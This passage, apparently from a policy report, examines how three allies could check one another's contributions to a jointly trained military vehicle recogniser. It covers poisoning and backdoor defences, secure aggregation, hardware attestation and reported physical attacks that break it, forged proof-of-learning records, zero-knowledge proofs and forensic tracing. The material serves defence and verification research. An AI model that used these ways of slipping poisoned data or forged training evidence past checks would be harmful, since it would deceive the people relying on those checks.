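Some newer results are encouraging. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested a defence called FeRA on ten participants that all joined every round, as allies would. FeRA kept a backdoor's success rate below 2 per cent even with uneven data. According to the paper, with fewer participants each bad one makes up a larger share, which can overwhelm detection. Three participants would therefore be a much harder test than ten.

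FLTrust does not depend on a majority, so in principle it suits a small group better. But someone has to supply the clean dataset. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) notes that this is not always realistic for regulated institutions such as banks and hospitals. If A supplied it for the recogniser, A's idea of a troop carrier would become the standard for judging B's and C's updates. The allies could instead build the dataset together from pictures each is willing to show the others and labels all three have agreed on.

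They could then use a simpler check, which Khan and colleagues list among the existing defences. The server combines the updates once with B's and once without, tests both versions, and rejects B's update if including it makes the results worse. Three partners can do this as easily as 32. But the outcome depends on the test pictures. If none of them shows the new vehicle that only C has encountered, C's update may appear only to make the results worse.

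### Why partners may want to hide their updates

Most of these checks require A to examine each partner's update, and B may have good reasons to object. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han showed that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the training images behind it. The attacker starts with a random picture and a guessed label, calculates the update these would have produced, and gradually adjusts the picture to bring that update closer to the real one. If the two updates match, the picture may be a close copy of the original.

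This works best when an update comes from one image or a few. An update that B computed from 31,200 images over five passes would reveal far less, though perhaps still something about an unusual image. If B had trained on images from a secret camera, it might not want to take that risk.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of the partners' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the secret numbers cancel in the total. Suppose the real updates from A, B and C are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the secret numbers are 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. If the first partner in each pair adds and the second subtracts, the server receives 8.1, 2.2 and −9.1, which sum to 1.2, the same total as the real updates.

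- A sends 0.1 + 5 + 3 = 8.1
- B sends 0.2 − 5 + 7 = 2.2
- C sends 0.9 − 3 − 7 = −9.1

The random numbers cancel out in the total, which is 1.2, so the server gets the correct mean of 0.4. In a real system, the partners would use far larger random numbers, and different ones for every weight.

This gives three partners less privacy than it gives 32. A runs the server and knows its own update, so it can subtract 0.1 from the total and learn that B's and C's updates add up to 1.1. If B told A its update, A would know C's exactly.

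Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting each partner's update, as Sun and colleagues point out. The server cannot apply a size limit or take a median, because the numbers it receives from each partner are meaningless on their own. It also has no readable update to keep for investigators, who would have to ask the partner for a copy after an accident.

### Checking an update without seeing it

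Input validation is meant to let A check B's update without learning its contents. B sends the hidden update with a cryptographic proof that it meets an agreed condition, such as a size limit, and A verifies the proof. In 2019, Sun and colleagues still described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

Several groups have since built working systems. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds proofs of each update's size to secure aggregation. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) can test updates against a wider range of conditions and has the participants help check one another's hidden updates. With 100 participants, a tenth of them corrupt, it trained a digit recogniser at 2.4 seconds per round. But it needs more than two thirds of the participants to be honest, so three partners could not use it to guard against a dishonest member.

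*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) reduced the data each participant had to send to less than a thirtieth of what earlier validation schemes required. A participant needed up to 80 seconds of computing to prove the size of an update with 250,000 entries. If the time grew in proportion, a vehicle recogniser with 25 million weights, a hundred times as many, would take each partner over two hours per round on the same hardware. A defence ministry has faster computers than the simulated participants in most laboratory tests, but drones that retrain in flight probably do not.

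Other designs are meant to compare updates while keeping them hidden. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds on Krum, which needs at least five participants to tolerate a single bad one. *DP2Guard* (2025) uses two servers and assumes that they do not share what they receive. In a test with uneven data and 40 per cent of participants corrupt, it kept 64.5 per cent accuracy on small photographs, while plain averaging fell below 10 per cent. A and B could run one server each, but C would have to trust two close allies not to share what their servers received.

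A proof of the update's size would not have caught B's mislabelled buses, because an update trained on wrong labels can be a normal size. Proving how B made the update requires separate evidence about B's data and computers.

### What a national acceptance test can establish

Even if every update passes its checks, the partners need to test the merged model, because some faults appear only after contributions are combined. C can do this even with secure aggregation, without seeing anyone's data or updates or having to judge whether its allies are honest.

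Suppose C shows the new version 3,000 pictures of civilian buses and it never labels one as a troop carrier. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. C can find the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001$$

C can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so with 300 pictures C could only say that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In B's record for round 12, the recogniser failed on six of 1,000 test buses. At the same confidence level, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent.

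At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a recogniser that processes 10,000 civilian buses a year could still mislabel up to ten of them. C also has to test the recogniser on real troop carriers, because a model that never labelled anything a troop carrier would pass the bus test.

The calculation is easy to misuse. If C's 3,000 pictures are frames from 30 short videos, with 100 frames of the same bus in each, they are closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

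The result also applies only to inputs like those C tested. From 3,000 pictures of buses on summer days, C learns almost nothing about how the model handles buses in snow. If C wants the same assurance for daylight, night and snow, it needs 3,000 independent pictures of each. A backdoor is the extreme case, because if its trigger is a pattern of reflectors that appears in none of C's pictures, the model could pass every test and still fail whenever an enemy uses that pattern.

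Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. A version that fails on exactly 0.1 per cent of buses has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If A sent 20 such versions and C tested each on new pictures, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64 per cent. If C used the same pictures every time, A's engineers might adjust the model until it did well on them. C should keep some of its test pictures secret, even from its allies, and replace them regularly.

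It helps if A and B run their own tests as well. Each has pictures of buses that the others lack, so together they are more likely to find a weakness than if all three relied on A's results. But they may disagree. Suppose A and B accept version 12 and C rejects it. C's crews can keep using version 11, but the next round of averaging works only if all three states start from the same weights. C would have to keep training version 12 without using it in operations, or leave the joint training until a later version passed its tests.

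## What attestation can prove about a partner's training

C's tests show how the merged model behaves on C's pictures, but not how B made its update. B stated in its record for round 12 that it had trained version 11 for five passes on 31,200 drone images, but A and C have little evidence of this beyond B's statement.

Attestation is checkable evidence that a partner ran a stated computation on stated data, code or hardware. The methods range from a digital signature, which takes almost no computation and establishes who sent a file, to a mathematical proof of every training step, which could take months for a single round. They all concern what B did with its images. No cryptography can establish whether the vehicles in those images really were troop carriers.

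### Signatures and logs

NATO's labelling standards let an ally bind a signature to a photograph, and civilian developers have built much the same thing for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that it can sign a model of any size in any format. B would use it like this:

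1. B's computer calculates a fingerprint of each file in the update.
2. B signs the list of fingerprints with a private key that only B holds.
3. A recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with B's public key.

An update with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can fingerprint in a second or so.

OpenSSF lets users sign with their own keys, so no ministry would have to rely on an ally to issue them. Users can also sign through Sigstore, a free public service that ties a signature to an online account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* tells whoever checks a model to specify which account should have signed it. Sigstore publishes its signatures in a log that anyone can search. That suits open-source software, but an enemy could use the log to see when B had released an update, so allies would presumably run a private one.

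The partners need a tamper-evident log, because a signature does not stop A from deleting an embarrassing update or B from signing a second version later. Each entry in the log contains the fingerprint of the one before. If A alters the entry for round 9 after a strike, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in round 10. B and C can detect this if they have kept a copy of the latest fingerprint. They also have to compare their copies, since A could show them different logs.

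If the partners share their signed updates with each other, B and C can recalculate A's average in a few seconds and see whether A added anything of its own to the merged model. They could not do this under secure aggregation, because they could not read the individual updates.

Several people and machines handle an update before it reaches A. In-toto, an open framework from the software industry, has each of them sign a record of the files they received and the files they passed on. Suppose B's annotators sign their labelled images on Monday, a hacker changes 250 labels on Tuesday, and training starts on Wednesday. The check fails because the files entering training no longer match the ones the annotators signed. If the hacker had changed the labels on Sunday, the annotators would have signed the altered files and the check would have passed. SLSA, a related scheme, grades how hard such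 records are to forge. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for models as well as ordinary software.

B can also commit to its training data without showing them to anyone. It fingerprints each image together with its label, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one short code remains. B sends A this code and keeps the images. If A later asks for image 17,004, B hands it over with about 15 intermediate fingerprints, and A can confirm that the image and its label were in the set. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, extended the OpenSSF signing method to datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

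Such a commitment would be valuable after a strike, because B could not quietly correct its labels before investigators arrived. But it does not show that B trained on those images, since B could commit to a clean set and train on another.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* warns of attackers who replace a model with a malicious one, of vulnerable training software, and of poisoned training data. Even if the signing key is never stolen, a signature on the finished file protects only against the first of these.

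### Evidence from protected hardware

To connect B's update to B's images, A needs evidence about the computer that did the training. Many server processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not supposed to be able to read. This area is called a trusted execution environment, and cloud companies sell the technology as confidential computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the protected area can also sign evidence that it ran the code the customer wanted.

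The usual vocabulary for this comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, so it defines roles but no compulsory format. For the recogniser, the roles might fall like this:

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who might fill it |
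|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | B's training machine |
| Endorser | Vouches that the machine can produce reliable evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the fingerprints of approved software | The allies' joint engineering team |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with an agreed policy | A laboratory in C |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A's server, which accepts or rejects the update |

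Before training, the verifier sends B's machine a fresh random number, so that B cannot reuse old evidence. The machine fingerprints each layer of its software as it starts, from the built-in start-up code to the training program. The training program then fingerprints the images it loads and the update it produces, and the processor signs the list of fingerprints with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The verifier checks the signature and looks for anything unexpected in the list.

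B may not want A to learn exactly which machines and software it uses. RFC 9334 describes a "passport" arrangement, in which B's machine sends its evidence to the verifier and gives A only the result. In the "background check" arrangement, A receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. B would probably prefer the passport arrangement, and might accept a laboratory in C as verifier more readily than one in A.

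If everything works, A learns, without seeing the images, that an approved program trained on images with a particular fingerprint and produced this update. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compares ways of checking AI computations, describes protected hardware as fast. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, points out that attestation identifies the code without showing that the code is correct. A machine that correctly applied a bad renaming rule would therefore pass.

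### Each ally holds its own machines

Chip makers designed these protections mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. These customers worry that the company's staff or software might look at their data, but assume that nobody will physically attack the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that users have to trust whoever houses the hardware not to tamper with it. B's training machines are in B's own building, so A would have to trust B, the partner it is trying to check, not to tamper with them.

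In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access can break the protection cheaply. In an attack called Battering RAM, a team at KU Leuven used a module that cost less than €50 to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then used an attack called WireTap to obtain the key that certain Intel machines use to sign their evidence. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put the cost of WireTap at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the attack took no more than 45 minutes.

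Researchers at the same two universities later broke the security of newer Intel and AMD servers, again for under $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took signing keys from an Intel machine that still counted as fully up to date, which let them forge evidence for work done on any computer. They also passed the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips while running their work without protection. Earlier estimates put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. Either sum is trivial for a defence ministry, but a disloyal technician could also afford the lower one.

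AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for this, because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the cause requires changing the processor's hardware. Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan.

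How much this weakens the case for protected hardware depends on what the allies fear. If a foreign hacker replaces B's training program over the network, attestation should still reveal the change on most chips. If B's annotators make honest mistakes, B has no reason to forge the attestation, but it will not reveal the mistakes. The physical attacks matter most when B's own ministry, or a spy inside it, wants to deceive A, which is also when A would most want independent evidence.

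Keeping the machines somewhere safer would help. Birkholz and colleagues note that an owner may reasonably trust devices on its own premises and distrust identical devices elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations, as well as the chip maker, vouch for machines. A tightly guarded data centre protects well against outsiders, but guards employed by B might not stop B itself from tampering. C could therefore choose to vouch only for machines that its own engineers had installed and sealed in B's building, or the three allies could train in a centre that they guard together.

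Whichever they choose, they also have to trust a few companies. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If A is the United States, B and C have to rely on keys controlled by companies under A's jurisdiction, and allied governments already worry about depending on American suppliers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang called this dependence a liability for international verification in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

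### Re-running part of the training

C could check B's work by repeating some of the training on its own computers. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a trainer save the model's weights at intervals and record the training data, its order and the settings used. A verifier then picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved version to the next, and checks that the resulting weights roughly match the saved ones.

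This method was designed to let a model's owner show that it had done the work of training, and a forgery counted as a success if it took less computing than honest training. That is the wrong test for an alliance, because B could train on 500 mislabelled buses, use as much computing as honest training, and supply a valid record of having done so.

The method can also accept forged records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to produce a record that passed verification with much less computing than the original training. The forger needed full access to the training data and the ability to modify them. Both would be hard for someone who had stolen another party's model to get, but B has both for its own images. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described false records that also passed, even though they contained at least one step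 that honest training could not have produced. To save effort, the verifier mainly checked the steps with the largest changes, so a forger could avoid detection by keeping the change in the false step small.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, changed the question to one that suits allies better, which is whether the trainer has given the verifier the model's true history, including the data it actually used. He suggests that the trainer commit to its settings and data before training begins. A partner that does so cannot later alter its history to fit whatever checks C runs. But he notes that this is hard to extend to training on data that do not exist at the start, which would be a problem for retraining on images that drones collect during a mission.

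*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks of this kind under the name proof-of-training-data. The verifier looks for odd jumps in the model's accuracy or weights and re-runs training for a few suspicious intervals. It can also test whether each saved version does unusually well on the examples it is supposed to have just seen, because models briefly overfit to recent data. The trainer commits to the random numbers it will use. Together, the checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Fixing the random numbers would also help against the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random start of training, as long as the trainer did not choose the numbers alone.

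Two computers rarely produce exactly the same result, which makes any re-run harder to judge. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order matters. Ordinary software gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). An AI chip divides a sum among thousands of small processors and adds the parts in whatever order they finish. Over many training steps the differences can grow. The verifier therefore has to accept a small discrepancy, which in simplified form looks like this:

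$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert} < \epsilon$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the weights that B saved at the start and end of the interval, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the weights C gets when it repeats the work. If B's weights moved a distance of 2 and C's result is 0.02 away from B's, the discrepancy is 1 per cent. The tolerance $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to allow for honest rounding differences, but a dishonest partner could then make changes that go undetected if they keep the discrepancy below $\epsilon$.

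Engineers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a language model with seven billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight Nvidia chips. For one common way of splitting a large model across chips, the available settings cut the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. A vehicle recogniser that trains on a single chip avoids the communication slowdown, but C would need to use the same type of chip as B.

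The recogniser is also small enough that C could repeat all of B's training, a round of five passes over 31,200 images. Repeating only a sample, a method invented for models that cost millions to train, could miss falsified work. Suppose B saves its weights ten times per pass, or 50 times in the round, and C repeats five of the 50 intervals, chosen at random. If B falsified ten intervals, C has a 69 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If B falsified only one, the chance is 10 per cent.

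Secrecy is the larger obstacle. The method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* assumes that the verifier receives the full training record, and nobody can repeat B's training without B's images. If B were willing to send them to C, the allies could pool their data instead. An inspector from C could repeat the training in B's building, on a computer that C supplies and B keeps afterwards. B would have to let the inspector see the images, or at least a machine that holds them, but no copies would leave the country.

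### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets B convince A that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. As Xia and colleagues describe, B first commits to its images and weights so that it can't change them later. It then expresses the training as a very large set of equations and proves that its secret numbers satisfy all of them. Some operations don't convert easily into equations, so B looks up their results in an agreed table and proves that it used only entries from that table.

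The sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use, shows how A can check a long calculation with a few random questions. Training consists mostly of enormous sums. Take a tiny one, and suppose B claims that this formula's four values, for $x$ and $y$ equal to 0 or 1, add up to 11:

$$g(x,y) = 2x + 3y + xy$$

1. B adds up the values for both choices of $y$ and sends the result as a formula in $x$, which is $5x+3$. A checks that this gives 3 and 8 for $x=0$ and $x=1$, a total of 11.
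2. A picks a random $x$, say 4, for which B's formula gives 23.
3. B sends the original formula with $x=4$, which is $7y+8$. A checks that this gives 8 and 15, a total of 23.
4. A picks a random $y$, say 2, for which the new formula gives 22. It compares this with $g(4,2)$, which is also 22.

To lie about the total, B would have had to send a false formula at some point. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so checking a point chosen at random from an extremely large range would almost certainly expose the lie. Four values took two rounds, and a million would take 20. In a real proof, A does not know the numbers behind $g$, so B proves that the last value is consistent with its earlier commitment.

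A proof of training takes much longer to produce than to check. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present Kaizen, a system that proves a whole training run, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on an image classifier with 10 million weights that trained on 16 examples at a time. Each training step took 22 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training had lasted. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower proving time for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step.

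Five passes over 31,200 images, 16 at a time, take 9,750 steps. The proof for one round would take 102 days at 15 minutes per step, or 149 days at 22 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a recogniser with 25 million weights would need eight months to a year. That is a modest size for drone footage, since the object detector YOLOv7 has about 37 million weights. The enemy might have replaced the vehicles in round 12's images before B finished the proof for that round.

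Other designs save time by proving less or by sharing work between steps. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines the proofs for many layers and training steps instead of handling them strictly in order. Xia and colleagues list VeriDP, which proves that a trainer limited each example's influence and added the promised amount of random noise, a common way to protect privacy. The proof takes up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. At that rate B's round would take about 15 days, but the proof covers these privacy steps, not every calculation in the training.

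Language models need a different approach because they are so much larger. Allies could fine-tune one with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original billions unchanged. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a proof for this kind of fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system that also ties the proof to a record of where the data came from and to rules on how the data may be used.

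| System | What B would prove | Largest model tested | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of ordinary training | 10 million weights | 15 to 22 minutes per step |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Fine-tuning steps on approved data | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts covered |

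Xia and colleagues put zkLoRA's overhead at about a thousand times the fine-tuning step itself. A thousand steps at the slowest listed rate would take about 69 hours. That might be acceptable for an intelligence analyst's assistant that the allies update once a month, but too slow for anything they retrain between flights. Memory can also be a limit. When Xia and colleagues tested the largest model with long texts, a 40-gigabyte chip was too small, and an 80-gigabyte chip took 327 seconds per step.

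zkLLMPoT is fast because it leaves out the training altogether. B commits to its finished weights, A then chooses some test material, and B proves what score those weights achieve on it. B can't adjust the model to the test because it committed first. For the recogniser, a similar system would let A test a model whose weights B wanted to keep secret. A would learn nothing about how B had trained it, and would have to show B the test pictures, so it would need new ones every time.

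*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than use because it runs for a long time, often involves chance, and each step depends on the last. It also describes an approach that could help after an accident. A trainer commits to its data and model and proves that training on that data produced the model. Auditors can later ask for the result of almost any calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. C could ask B how many of its images resembled the bus and were labelled "troop carrier", and B could answer without showing any of them.

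Another problem is that most of these systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so B proves a slightly different calculation from the one its chips would normally do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove randomly selected parts of the actual calculation instead. They estimate that this would raise the trainer's costs by 2 to 10 per cent, whereas an earlier estimate was that proofs would multiply the work by about 500,000. They expect a working demonstration within three years, but 13 research problems remain open. The most serious is proving the step in which a model learns from its errors.

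### Training on data that nobody sees

The allies could also avoid checking B's training by doing it together. Secure multi-party computation can carry out the whole training on hidden data, whereas secure aggregation only adds up the partners' updates. Each partner splits every secret number into random pieces that add up to it, and gives one piece to each partner. The partners calculate with their pieces, and only the combined result is readable.

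Each partner can do additions on its own, but training also requires multiplication, and the partners have to exchange messages to multiply. That makes the method slow over the satellite links that many coalitions depend on. Some versions detect a partner that departs from the agreed procedure, while those that need less computation assume that everyone follows it. In an alliance of three, many designs also fail if two partners combine their pieces.

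Cybernetica, an Estonian company, has worked on this for the American armed forces. Its chief scientific officer, Bogdanov, describes several projects in *On collaborative artificial intelligence and cybersecurity operations between allies*. He writes that VORMSI, a project with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, took steps towards a standard way for allies to exchange information about cyberattacks. PAI-MACHINE, which the US Navy's Office of Naval Research Global funds, works towards allied AI systems that use cryptographic protocols.

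Bogdanov's case for the technology is partly political: allies with fewer resources would keep control of their data, and each partner would run its own part of the infrastructure instead of depending on one large ally. He proposes starting with low-risk pilots, such as combined European and American health statistics. But the paper is a proposal from a company that sells this kind of technology. It contains no measurements, so it does not show whether three armed forces could train a vehicle recogniser this way in an acceptable time.

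Even if they could, the computation would combine whatever the partners put into it. B's mislabelled buses would go in as random pieces, so A could not inspect them.

### What a random audit would find

Somebody eventually has to look at the pictures, but B need not show all of them, because an inspector can check a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for C's bus test. If 1 per cent of the records are corrupted, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance ($1-0.99^{300}$) of containing at least one of them. If only 250 in a million are corrupted, as in the earlier example of C's documents, that chance falls to about 7 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 12,000 records to raise it to 95 per cent.

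The chance of finding an error depends heavily on the size of the collection. In B's 31,200 images, 250 bad ones are 0.8 per cent of the total, and 300 checks would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspector can also concentrate on the category that matters. If all 250 errors in the million records are among 5,000 labelled "troop carrier", they make up 5 per cent of that group, and 60 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Checking the records labelled "bus" would find none of them, because the mislabelled buses are labelled "troop carrier".

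The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises an error on sight. He might miss one in the label for a requisitioned bus, especially if he had B's own labelling guide open. C should send an inspector who works from the joint guide, and he should look at each picture before seeing B's label.

B commits cryptographically to the whole collection before anyone chooses the sample, so it cannot correct the selected records before C inspects them. B and C then choose the sample together, for example by each supplying a secret number and using the sum to select the records. C's inspector sees 300 images, perhaps only on a screen in B's building, and the intermediate fingerprints prove that they belong to the committed set. If B has also let C's inspector re-run the round from the same set, C has evidence about both the labels and the training. The allies could do all of this now for a small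 recogniser, with ordinary computers and a few days of an inspector's time.

None of the methods below proves that the data are true or correctly labelled. An audit comes closest, but it gives only a probability, and the inspector can misread a picture.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals of secret data | Whom or what one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and log | Who signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | Nothing beyond the signed file | The signer's protection of its key, and partners who compare logs |
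| Commitment to a dataset | That records shown later belong to the original set | Only the records shown | That the partner trained on this set and not another |
| Protected hardware | Which program ran, and on which data if the program records them | Details of the machine and software | The chip maker, and whoever has physical possession of the machine |
| Partial re-run | That the repeated intervals match the partner's account, within a tolerance | The data for those intervals, and often the whole training record | The inspector, and the random choice of intervals |
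| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That the stated calculation on committed data produced this model | Almost nothing | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | How a committed model performs on chosen tests | The score | The mathematics, and the choice of tests |
| Multi-party computation | In the stronger versions, that everyone followed the agreed procedure | The finished model, and whatever someone can infer from it | That too few partners collude to reconstruct the data |
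| Random audit | That errors above a certain rate are unlikely | The sampled records | The inspector's judgement, and the random choice of records |

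## Tracing a harmful behaviour to a contribution

After the strike on the bus, investigators know which label the recogniser gave but not why. They can start by loading the version that was on C's drone and running it on the drone's picture of the bus. If it labels the bus "troop carrier" again, they can try versions 11, 10 and 9 in turn until one labels it correctly. This shows when the fault appeared but not whose contribution introduced it.

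There may be no faulty contribution to find, because every model makes some mistakes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adapts its tracing method to separate mistakes planted by an attacker from ordinary ones. In a test with 50 of each, the method correctly sorted 96 per cent of the planted mistakes and 98 per cent of the ordinary ones. B's mislabelled buses would fall between the two, since bad labels caused the error but nobody planted it.

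### Retraining without one partner

The most direct experiment is to train the model again without one partner's data and see whether the mistake disappears. Suppose the allies began with a model that mislabelled 2 per cent of civilian buses as troop carriers. Investigators train it again on every combination of the partners' data, with these invented results:

| Data used | Buses mislabelled |
|---|---|
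| None, or one partner's alone | 2% |
| A and C, or B and C | 2% |
| A and B | 20% |
| A, B and C | 20% |

A harmful behaviour could come from two allies' data combined. For example, B's annotators might have labelled requisitioned buses as troop carriers, but only in sharp close-ups. The model might have learned from A's pictures, all correctly labelled, to classify distant, blurred vehicles the same way as sharp ones. Only a model trained on both sets of pictures would label distant civilian buses as troop carriers.

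Removing either A's or B's data lowers the error rate by 18 points. The two effects add up to 36 points, twice the excess investigators are trying to explain.

The Shapley method, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation, avoids this double counting. It imagines the partners joining one at a time and averages what each adds over all six possible orders. Whichever of A and B joins second adds 18 points, and everyone else adds nothing. B joins after A in three of the orders, so its share is:

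$$\frac{18+18+18+0+0+0}{6} = 9$$

A's share is also 9, and C's is 0.

Suppose instead that A and B had bought the same mislabelled pictures, and that either set was enough to raise the error rate to 20 per cent. Removing one partner at a time would then leave the error rate at 20 per cent and seem to clear everybody. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen in an idealised setting when several participants hold the same bad data.

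| | Both A and B needed | Either A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A | 18 points | 0 |
| Effect of removing B | 18 points | 0 |
| Effect of removing C | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley shares of A, B and C | 9, 9 and 0 | 9, 9 and 0 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, although the facts are very different. Investigators should therefore report the result for every combination as well as the shares.

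### C's share is zero, but C fired

Lawyers call harm cumulative when several contributions together produce it and none would have caused it alone. The extra errors are cumulative if both A's and B's data were needed to produce them. The deaths remain an indivisible injury regardless of the Shapley shares.

A's 9 points do not make it legally responsible. Its pictures and labels were accurate, so D would have to find some other fault, such as releasing the version without testing it.

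C's zero does not show that C is blameless either, because C installed the recogniser and fired the missile. At an error rate of 20 per cent, a test on 30 independent pictures of buses would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake. If C skipped that test, the calculation leaves out that failure because it covers only training data.

An analyst could also count C's decision to use the recogniser as a contribution, alongside A's and B's data. Without that decision, the recogniser would not lead C's forces to strike any bus. C's use alone would expose 2 per cent of buses to a wrong label, and the other 18 percentage points would require all three contributions. The Shapley shares are then 6 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. C's share goes from the smallest to the largest only because the analyst has changed what counts as a contribution.

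A court still has to decide which states broke a rule. If it found both B and C responsible, shares like these might help it divide the compensation, but the states would first have to agree on what to count.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Testing every combination of three partners' contributions takes only seven training runs, because the starting model already covers the case with no contributions. Doing the same for NATO's 32 members would take more than four billion. Testing each of B's 31,200 images separately would take 31,200 runs. Researchers therefore estimate influence from records of the original training.

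Investigators can work out which changes to the weights would make "troop carrier" more likely for the picture of the bus, then measure how far each partner's updates moved the weights that way. Jia and colleagues calculate a score for each partner $i$:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t) \cdot g_t^i$$

Here $g_t^i$ is the partner's update in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is how strongly the server applied the updates. $\nabla \ell$ is a list of how the loss for the bus picture $x$ with the wrong label $y$ changes as each weight rises. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means the partner made the mistake more likely.

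For example, a model might have two weights and be trained for one round, with $\alpha_t = 1$ and a loss list of (0.5, −0.2). If B's update is (−0.3, 0.1), the products are −0.15 and −0.02, which sum to −0.17, so B scores 0.17. If A's update is (0.1, 0.2), the products are 0.05 and −0.04, which sum to 0.01, so A scores −0.01.

An innocent partner can also get a high score. If B has many pictures of real troop carriers, its updates may push every picture towards that label. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, using a picture of random noise. An innocent partner with many troop carriers scores high on both, while a corrupt one scores high mainly on the bus. In one test on small photographs, using the first score alone led to accusations against ten of the 80 honest participants. Using both scores cleared all of them.

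### How well forensic methods work

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace individual training examples rather than partners. Their method needs all the training data in one place:

1. It estimates how forgetting each example would change the model's weights, and sorts the examples into two groups by that effect.
2. It adjusts the model to forget one group.
3. If the model becomes no less confident in the wrong label, it discards that group as innocent.
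4. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can discard no more.

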